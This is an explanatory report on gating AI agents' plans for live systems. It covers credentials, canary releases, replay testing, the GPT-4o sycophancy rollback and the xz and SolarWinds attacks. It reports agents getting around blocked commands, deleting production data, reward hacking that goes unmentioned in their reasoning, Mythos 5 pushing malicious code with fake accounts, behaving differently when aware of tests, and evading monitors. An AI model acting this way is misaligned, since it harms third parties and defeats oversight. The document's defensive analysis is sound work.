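Narrow credentials work best because they don't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous command. An agent without access to production can't change it, whichever command it tries. Command filters are weaker because an agent can get the same result another way. In the Rootly interview, Grigorev recalls a post about an agent that was not allowed to use a deletion command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a user refuses permission.

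Some operations agents now have very little access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one that an Amazon team uses to investigate alarms on the service behind Kiro. It can only read the team's AWS accounts. This restriction hardly limits its work, because 96.9% of its actions are reads. In one case it posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after a 2:33 a.m. alarm, and the engineer on call decided what to do.

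Leaving that decision to a person makes sense while diagnoses are unreliable. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026) says that Claude is excellent at searching logs but still confuses correlation with causation. An agent that blames the wrong component will propose the wrong change, even if every command in the plan is correct.

Read-only access does not prevent the shop's agent from making changes if the agent can read a folder that contains an administrator's token. The PocketOS agent gained the power to delete by reading a file. Operators therefore need to keep administrators' tokens where agents can't read them and make the tokens expire quickly.

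There is little evidence of how much these controls help. None of the operators in the five cases has published incident counts from before and after its repairs. Somarouthu reports faster diagnosis, which is a different benefit. The closest thing to a measured effect comes from Anthropic, which examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting production data, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work. The harm was also graded by a model. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

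### Why the incidents give no failure rate

Several groups now collect reports of AI agent incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the data security company Cyera, counts 344 verified cases among more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. In 188 of them, an agent caused harm without any attacker. The failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in that time. 188 failures would be about one in 5,300 if agents carried out a million tasks, or one in 5.3 million if they carried out a billion. The count also leaves out failures that companies never disclosed.

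The lists also overlap, so their totals can't be added. The AI Incident Database's entry on DataTalks.Club, *Incident 1424*, relies on Grigorev's own post and one news article. The lists count different things, too. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) has 487 records, but it separates those that caused real harm, such as the Replit deletion, from those that only demonstrated an attack, such as an email that researchers used to extract data from Microsoft's Copilot.

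Lists of incidents also exaggerate how severe a typical failure is, because these reports, like public reports of outages, skew towards serious cases. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) rated 326 of 547 incidents (60%) as high or critical severity, and 31.1% involved data loss. Because of this skew, the data cannot support the paper's conclusion that agents "rarely fail safely".

People make such mistakes too, as the Rogers outage showed, but comparing them with agents requires the same missing figure, the total number of changes agents have made. In the British regulator's review, 1.6% of changes led to an incident. This is a rough baseline, since most of those changes were made before AI agents existed, but there is no equivalent rate for agents' changes. Anthropic's experiment compared people and a classifier as approvers, so it does not show whether agents or engineers make changes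 more safely.

The people involved disagree about how much the agent mattered. Amazon says a person could have caused the same outage. Grigorev accepts the blame but says someone working by hand would have known not to unpack the production state file and then run a destroy command. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames such cases on tools that make destruction too easy. Madden works for Prisma's maker and has a new version to promote, but safer tools would guard equally against mistakes by people and agents.

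An operator could settle the question for its own systems with a randomised trial like the one suggested for advisory boards, randomly assigning similar changes to engineers and agents with the same permissions and gates. It would need about 2,900 changes in each group to distinguish a 1.6% incident rate from a 0.8% rate, at the significance level and power used earlier for canaries. It would also have to record the harm from each incident, because an agent that causes half as many incidents is no improvement if one of them deletes the database and its backups.

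## Which AI-generated plans can be tried on a small scale first?

An operator can usefully try a plan on a small scale if the plan repeats nearly the same action on many separate things, such as servers or customers, and if any harm would appear quickly and be reversible. Many AI-generated plans fail at least one of these conditions, and the operator then has to rely on rehearsal, approval, or limits on what the executor may do. Even a plan that meets the conditions can pass its trial and still do harm, as OpenAI found when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025.

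### What a canary needs

A canary needs many similar units, because results on a few predict results on the rest only if the units are alike. Suppose an agent plans to reformat a shop's 400 customer records, ten of which belong to businesses and have an extra tax field. A random sample of 20 records has about a 60% chance of containing no business records. The operator can prevent this by including some records of each kind in the sample, but only if they know that the kinds exist.

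To be tried on a small scale first, a plan also needs a metric that shows harm before the rollout widens. Google advises that a canary last at least as long as one unit of work, so if an agent takes three days to settle an insurance claim, a one-hour canary reveals almost nothing. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) describes how the hosting company Vercel releases changes to 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users, with six hours at each stage. Everyone has the change after a day, which is too soon to catch harm that appears only in complaints three weeks later.

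The units in a trial should have little effect on each other, or the trial will misestimate the plan's effect. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, tested this on the rental site Airbnb. They raised the guest fee on some listings and lowered it on others. In one part of the experiment they assigned fees listing by listing, and in the other they gave whole groups of similar listings the same fee. By comparing the two parts, they estimated that 32.6% of the loss of bookings measured listing by listing was due to interference. Guests who avoided a more expensive listing could book a cheaper one nearby, which lowered bookings in one group and raised them in the other. If the fee rose everywhere, guests would have no cheaper neighbour to switch to. Interference exaggerated the harm in this trial, but it can also hide harm,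 as when a canary overloads a database it shares with the old version and slows both.

Finally, a canary needs to be reversible, because it exposes real customers to a change that may be bad. This condition is less strict than the others, since an operator can waive it if the loss on the first few units is small enough to accept. An operator might accept the embarrassment of sending fifty customers a wrong email, but not the deletion of a production database, which may end the company.

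### Five plans

The table applies the four conditions to five plans that an AI might write.

| Plan | Many similar units | Harm shows quickly | Little interaction | Undo | Main gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update across a fleet | Yes, if the canary includes each type of machine | Usually | Mostly | Usually | Canary |
| Mass email | Yes | Bounces do, false statements may not | Partly | No | A person reads a sample, then a small first batch |
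| Migration of one shared database | No | Often | No | Until someone deletes the old data | Rehearsal on a copy, with separate approval for the deletion |
| Change to a firm's prices | Yes | Sales do, loss of trust may not | No | Of the price, but not of the lost trust | Approval within fixed limits, then a trial by region |
| Single negotiation | No | No | No | No | Limits set beforehand, with approval of each binding offer |

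Software updates are best suited to a small-scale trial, although even they can't always be undone. As paddo points out, a company can't roll back a mobile app that people have already installed, so it has to ship risky features switched off.

Email providers already expect a kind of staged rollout. Spam Resource (2026) summarises Google's advice for when Gmail temporarily refuses a sender's messages. The sender should stop for 15 minutes, send one test message and, if it arrives, stay below the earlier limit for 24 hours. The sender can then increase the volume by 25% to 100% a day. Starting from 1,000 messages a day, it would take 10 to 31 days to reach a million a day. But a bad first batch harms the rest of the campaign because, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines*, frequent spam reports make later messages from the same domain more likely to count as spam.

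A small batch also tests delivery better than it tests content. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI agents that tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained factual errors, but the agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen reached anyone. Counting bounced messages would have exposed the invented addresses after the first ten emails, but someone would have had to read the emails to find the factual errors.

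Price trials can themselves do harm. The delivery company Instacart let retailers show shoppers different prices at random to learn what they would pay. According to the Associated Press article *Instacart ends program where users see different prices for the same item* (2025), an investigation found five prices for the same dozen eggs at one store, from $3.99 to $4.79. Godoy of Reuters reports gaps of up to 23% on some groceries. Instacart ended the tests in December 2025, after offering them for about two years. Sales figures would have shown how shoppers reacted to each price, but not how they would react to learning about the experiment. If a firm charges everyone in a region the same price, shoppers are less likely to find such differences, but the firm has only a few regions to compare instead of thousands of shoppers.

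Almost no part of a negotiation can be tried on a small scale first. If an agent opens talks on the shop's warehouse lease with too high an offer, the landlord learns what the shop is willing to pay, and withdrawing the offer doesn't change that. The shop can instead set a maximum rent and lease length in advance and withhold the agent's authority to sign.

### Dry runs, simulation, replay and parallel running

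A dry run, such as `terraform plan`, lists the actions a plan would take without carrying them out. Dry runs can mislead because even a correct list of actions gives little information about their effects. For example, a dry run of a mass email might show the right 50,000 recipients and the right text, but not that the discount code in the text has expired.

Simulation goes further and imitates the system's response. Google says that artificial requests test much of a program's code but few of its possible states, such as a cache that has filled up over several days. Artificial requests to a billing system could also charge real credit cards, but if engineers leave out the payment step to prevent this, that step goes untested. In a simulated negotiation, a second model might play the landlord, but it would have only the shop's information about the landlord and might give way more easily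 than the real one.

An operator can instead replay past traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company does this for new models. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes the old model's last answer, has the new model write another, and counts the answers that show misbehavior. It tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast of the misbehavior rate was off by a factor of 1.5.

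Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that replay correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases with a large change, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But across all 20 misbehaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, they found no evidence that replay was more accurate than assuming nothing would change.

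Their worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The replay forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the rate after release was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real one. Better engineering should reduce that kind of error, but other limits will be harder to remove. Like a small canary, a replay will probably miss a very rare failure, and people may use a new model differently from the old one.

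Replay is harder for agents, because their tools act on live systems. In a trial with 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses. A realistic simulated session can still leave out a rare response that matters, such as a database error halfway through a deletion.

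The new version can also run in parallel with the old one, receiving a copy of each live request while the operator discards its answers. This tests it on current, realistic requests, but the two versions can affect each other. In Google's example they share a cache, so one version may look faster than it is because it finds answers the other has just stored. A parallel run also doesn't show how people would respond to the new version's answers. The shop could compare an agent's proposed prices with its current ones for a month without learning whether anyone would pay the new prices.

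These substitutes therefore suit the database migration much better than the price change or the negotiation. The shop can rehearse every step of the migration on a copy of its data, but it can't rehearse how its customers or landlord will react in the same way.

### ChatGPT: an update that won its trial

Updates to AI models seem well suited to canary releases, because the company has many users and still has the old model to return to. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. However, it is difficult to find a good metric for judging the update.

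In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update passed OpenAI's automated tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares them with the rest, and the users who got the update seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that they were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI began releasing it on 24 April and reached everyone the next day.

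The model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours.

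A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because people tend to like flattery and the fault itself improved the metrics. The training had the same weakness, since the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores the model was trained to raise. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the score that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

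OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback only partly fixed the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, gave expert testers' impressions more weight, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. In September 2026 it withheld a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety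 concerns* (2026). This shows that OpenAI is willing to stop a release, but not that the 2025 reforms were the reason.

### Claude Code: three changes at once

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Dates | Why the checks did not stop it |
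|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before each answer, by default | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits, and Anthropic misjudged which users would prefer |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user resumed an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept deleting it on every later turn, but only in sessions idle for over an hour |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Weeks of testing showed no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

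The first change was a mistaken trade-off that no test could have settled without asking users. The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. Because the three changes reached different users on different dates, together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback.

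A canary with the right metric might well have caught the idle-session bug. The repeated deletions also prevented Claude Code from reusing stored text, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Comparing resumed sessions in the old and new versions could have revealed the lost reuse within hours. The harm from the shorter messages would have been harder to catch. If the 3% drop meant a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, a canary would have needed about 3,800 tasks for each version, according to the formula used earlier, and Claude Code often can't detect whether a user's task really succeeded.

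Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, including tests that remove one line at a time. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Changes that might make the model less capable will get longer bake times and gradual rollouts.

### Breaking a plan into small actions

Canaries could arguably cover many more plans than the table suggests, because a plan that looks like one large decision can often be carried out in small steps. The shop can move its customers to a new database a hundred at a time if it first splits the data by customer. It can change the price of one product before changing 5,000. An agent that negotiates with 200 courier firms can start with ten small contracts, and the shop can check the terms before the agent continues. Each small step limits the harm and provides evidence about the next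 one.

Trying a few actions first works only if the actions are alike, and the phases of Rogers's network upgrade were not. The courier firms may also compare terms, so the first ten contracts could affect the other 190.

Some harm depends on scale. A competitor may ignore a 5% price cut on one product but respond to the same cut on all 5,000, in which case the small trial would overstate the profit from the full rollout.

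Small changes can also add up even when each one passes its checks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models gradually began to mention goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming at the time, and rose again with later models. The habit came mainly from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit then spread to responses without it.

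A canary that compares each version only with the previous one can miss this kind of drift. If each release makes a fault 20% more common and the canary allows increases of up to 25%, ten releases will all pass and the fault will be about six times as common. The operator can catch this by also comparing each release with a fixed older version. For an agent that changes prices every day, the operator would limit both the size of each change and the total change since the last human review.

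Other actions, such as signing a lease or deleting the last copy of a database, cannot be divided. A person has to approve them beforehand, using whatever evidence the smaller steps have produced.

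## Do the gates still work if the author of a plan can anticipate them?

Some gates still work, but those that rely on a sample, a track record or the author's own explanation become much weaker. Most software gates are designed to catch honest mistakes. A canary has a fair chance of revealing a mistake because nobody has designed the mistake to get past it. An author who knows what the canary measures can write a change that passes and does harm later. Attackers got harmful code through several gates at SolarWinds in 2020 and in the xz Utils project in 2024. An AI model could also write harmful changes that pass, without any aim to harm, if its training rewarded passing the check.

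### xz Utils: a trusted maintainer

xz Utils is a free set of compression tools that many versions of the Linux operating system include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how an attacker using the name Jia Tan took over much of the work. Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021, and useful ones followed. In 2022, other accounts, probably fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to bring in a new maintainer. By the end of that year Tan could change the code directly. As co-maintainer, Tan needed nobody's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

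In February 2024, Tan published a release containing a backdoor, hidden code that let the attacker run commands on some servers without logging in. Freund discovered it five weeks later while investigating slow logins on a pre-release version of Debian Linux, where a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*).

Most of the usual gates had failed by then. Tan put the harmful code where reviewers were unlikely to look. An automated tool that finds memory errors raised an alarm, but Tan published a supposed fix that drew attention away from the real cause. Tan had also arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's testing service for open-source software, and had turned off its testing of one feature for a stated technical reason. That may have been innocent, but it meant an author was adjusting a check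 on their own work. Signatures, which prove who published a file, gave no protection either. In the email discussion that followed Freund's message, Anthony Liguori concluded that the attacker clearly had the signing key.

Staged release limited the damage. Linux distributions try new software in pre-release versions first, and Freund found that the backdoor was mostly confined to those. They served as a canary, but detection depended on luck because nobody had set out to measure login times. If someone had chosen that metric, an automated comparison could have detected the rise from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds within a few logins.

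Tan's record of good work gave false reassurance. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for canaries, 200 harmless changes by an honest engineer put an upper bound of 1.5% on the chance that the next similar change is harmful. The same record gives no such bound if the author is waiting for the right moment to cause harm.

### SolarWinds: clean source, altered program

SolarWinds makes Orion, a network management product that many Fortune 500 companies and US government agencies used. Attackers broke into the company's development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion, according to Krebs on Security (2021). CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they used, which altered one file during the build, the step that turns source code into a finished program, and restored the original afterwards. The attackers took care to avoid build errors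 and warnings.

A reviewer could therefore have read every line of the stored source code and found nothing wrong. The Hacker News (2021) reports that the attackers had compromised the code-signing system as well as the build system. Even a signature from an uncompromised system would not have helped, because a signature shows only that a program has not changed since it was signed.

A canary would have had little to detect, because the attackers sent further malware to only the few hundred customers who interested them, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that two customers contacted support about what later appeared to be signs of the attack, but SolarWinds did not make the connection at the time. The compromise became public in December 2020, 15 months after the break-in.

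| Gate | xz Utils | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a colleague | The author no longer needed approval | The source code that reviewers could see was clean |
| Automated checks | One raised an alarm, and the author explained it away | The build gave no errors or warnings |
| Signature | The attacker apparently held the key | The attackers had compromised the signing system |
| Early release stage | A user noticed slow logins by chance | Most customers had no visible problem |

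An independent rebuild could have exposed at least part of each attack. If someone builds the program from the reviewed source on an unconnected machine and gets a different result, something changed along the way. Part of the xz backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source, and Arch Linux switched to building xz from the public source as soon as the attack was discovered. The equivalent for an AI's plan is a separate system that compares the executor's actions with the approved list.

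### Training that rewards passing the check

Developers train AI models partly by rewarding outputs that score well. A model that gets the score without doing the task as intended is reward hacking. If the shop rewarded its agent whenever an evaluator approved a plan, training could make the plans look safer without making them safer.

Google saw something similar when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while mentions of it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs are a fair measure of the hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the unmentioned ones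 rose from 11 to 46. A reviewer who looked only for admissions would have thought the model was hacking less.

This was a small run and not part of any released model. But in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

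Newer models may have less of this tendency. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, relays a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging, but the results would not include any cheating that the tests failed to detect.

### Explanations that persuade

An AI's plan usually comes with a fluent explanation, and a reviewer who reads only the explanation may approve a bad plan. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, shows how wrong such an explanation can be.

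In July 2026, UK AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it, much as other accounts had pressured Collin. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

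Mythos 5 had wrongly stated that the maintainer was simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model's reasons were often invalid. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too.

The investigators then resumed the task in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four pieces, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the investigators also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate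 could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm.

This is evidence for separating the evaluator from the planner. Even the same model may judge better when asked a direct question than when acting during a long task. But the evaluator needs the facts from an independent source, because the models also gave invalid reasons when they answered questions. The wording of the question also matters. When the investigators simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

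A persuasive explanation can mislead an automated reviewer too. After an earlier incident of its own, Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify its actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research that found monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

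### Behaviour under observation

A canary or a rehearsal predicts later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Opus 5.5, the one model that did not attack in AISI's simulation, also showed more awareness that it might be in a test, which AISI thinks may partly explain its better behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of training or because of test awareness.

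Test awareness is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A Chinese news report on the same research, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes changed their behaviour depending on whether a monitor was present.

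Anthropic looked for effects of test awareness inside the model as well as in what it wrote. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge model linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report how large the effect was, or whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse.

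To see why this matters for a gate, suppose an agent proposes a harmful step in 5% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, the operator will measure a rate of

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%

The true rate on live work is more than eight times as high. More tests of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the rate during testing. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work would help, and so would measuring harm in live use.

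### Gates with the same blind spots

Operators often add gates hoping that one will catch what another misses. If three gates each miss 20% of faulty plans and their misses are independent, 0.8% of them (0.2³) get through all three. If all three miss the same plans, 20% get through.

Real gates are probably somewhere in between. The next table assumes that a certain share of faults is invisible to every gate and that the gates miss the rest independently. Each gate still misses 20% of all faults.

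| Faults that no gate can see | Get through three gates | Get through four gates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

As gates are added, the faults that all of them miss soon matter more than the number of gates, even if those faults are few. If three gates all miss the same 5% of faults, a fourth of the same kind achieves almost nothing, but a different kind of gate that could detect half of those faults would help much more.

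Studies suggest that language models share many of their blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer.

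Using a different company's model as the evaluator helps only a little. After controlling for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about two percentage points in the first set and seven in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure and warned that it could weaken panels of AI judges.

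Suppose a plan's evaluator works out its own answer and objects if the planner's is different. If the evaluator is wrong on half of the questions that the planner gets wrong, and their wrong answers match a third of the time, it will miss 17% of the planner's errors. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, it will miss 30%.

A specialised judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and models built for making decisions grade work against written criteria. The two kinds made correlated errors, and the errors were no less correlated in more expensive versions. Some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human graders. None of these studies tested the review of plans for live systems, so how much errors overlap there is unknown.

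People and AI can share blind spots too. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, human testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, a smaller share than they refused overall. Human review is therefore not automatically an independent gate.

### Which defences hold against intent

Three defences address these problems: a plan is a fixed text that anyone can re-examine, mechanical rules apply however persuasive the plan is, and an operator can deny the executor power over its own checks. The table compares them with two better-known defences.

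| Defence | Against honest error | Against an author that anticipates it |
|---|---|---|
| Good track record | Good evidence about similar changes | Almost no evidence |
| Canary | Catches faults that appear while it runs | Limits harm while it runs, but a pass means little |
| Re-examining a fixed plan | Works well if the reviewers differ | Works only if the plan is complete and the executor follows it exactly |
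| Mechanical rules | Catch the faults they cover | Resist persuasion, but the author may find a case they leave out |
| No power over the checks | Prevents accidental damage to them | Holds, unless someone grants that power |

Several reviewers can check a fixed plan separately before anything runs. This helps only if someone reads the plan in time; the xz code was public, but nobody reported the backdoor for five weeks. The operator could show one evaluator only the commands, so that a persuasive explanation has no effect. That evaluator would miss some clues, since Google's model mentioned almost 89% of its hacks before the penalty took effect. In one AISI test, researchers told Mythos 5.2 to try to leave a weakly protected simulated sandbox, while a monitor read its actions but not its reasoning. Of the attempts the model carried out, 45% succeeded without an alarm, compared with less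 than 15% for earlier models. A second evaluator should therefore see the reasoning too, and either one should be able to reject the plan.

Mechanical rules, such as policy as code, produce the same result however good the explanation is. Without an internet connection, Mythos 5 could not have contacted the real maintainer, whatever it concluded about who was simulated. AISI no longer provides internet access by default in these tests. Broad limits of this kind and narrow credentials both leave a plan's author fewer gaps to find than a list of forbidden commands does.

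Denying the executor power over its checks is the strongest of the three replies, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the author will try. The attackers in both software cases gained control of some of the checks on their own work. Rein (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that operators should protect the systems that record an agent's actions as carefully as other critical security systems, since a log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. Rein adds that current AIs still seem fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, but AISI expects this weakness to help less in future. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

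The people who control the checks can still give that control away, as Collin did under pressure. An operator can require two people from different teams to approve any increase in an agent's access, and to confirm the reason for it with someone they already know.

To find out how well a gate catches faults designed to get past it, the operator has to test it with faults chosen by people who know how it works. Suppose the operator plants 100 ordinary mistakes in copies of past plans and the gate catches 86. A separate team that has studied the gate then plants 100 more, and the gate catches 40. The operator should rely on the lower figure for any agent whose training may have rewarded it for getting plans approved.
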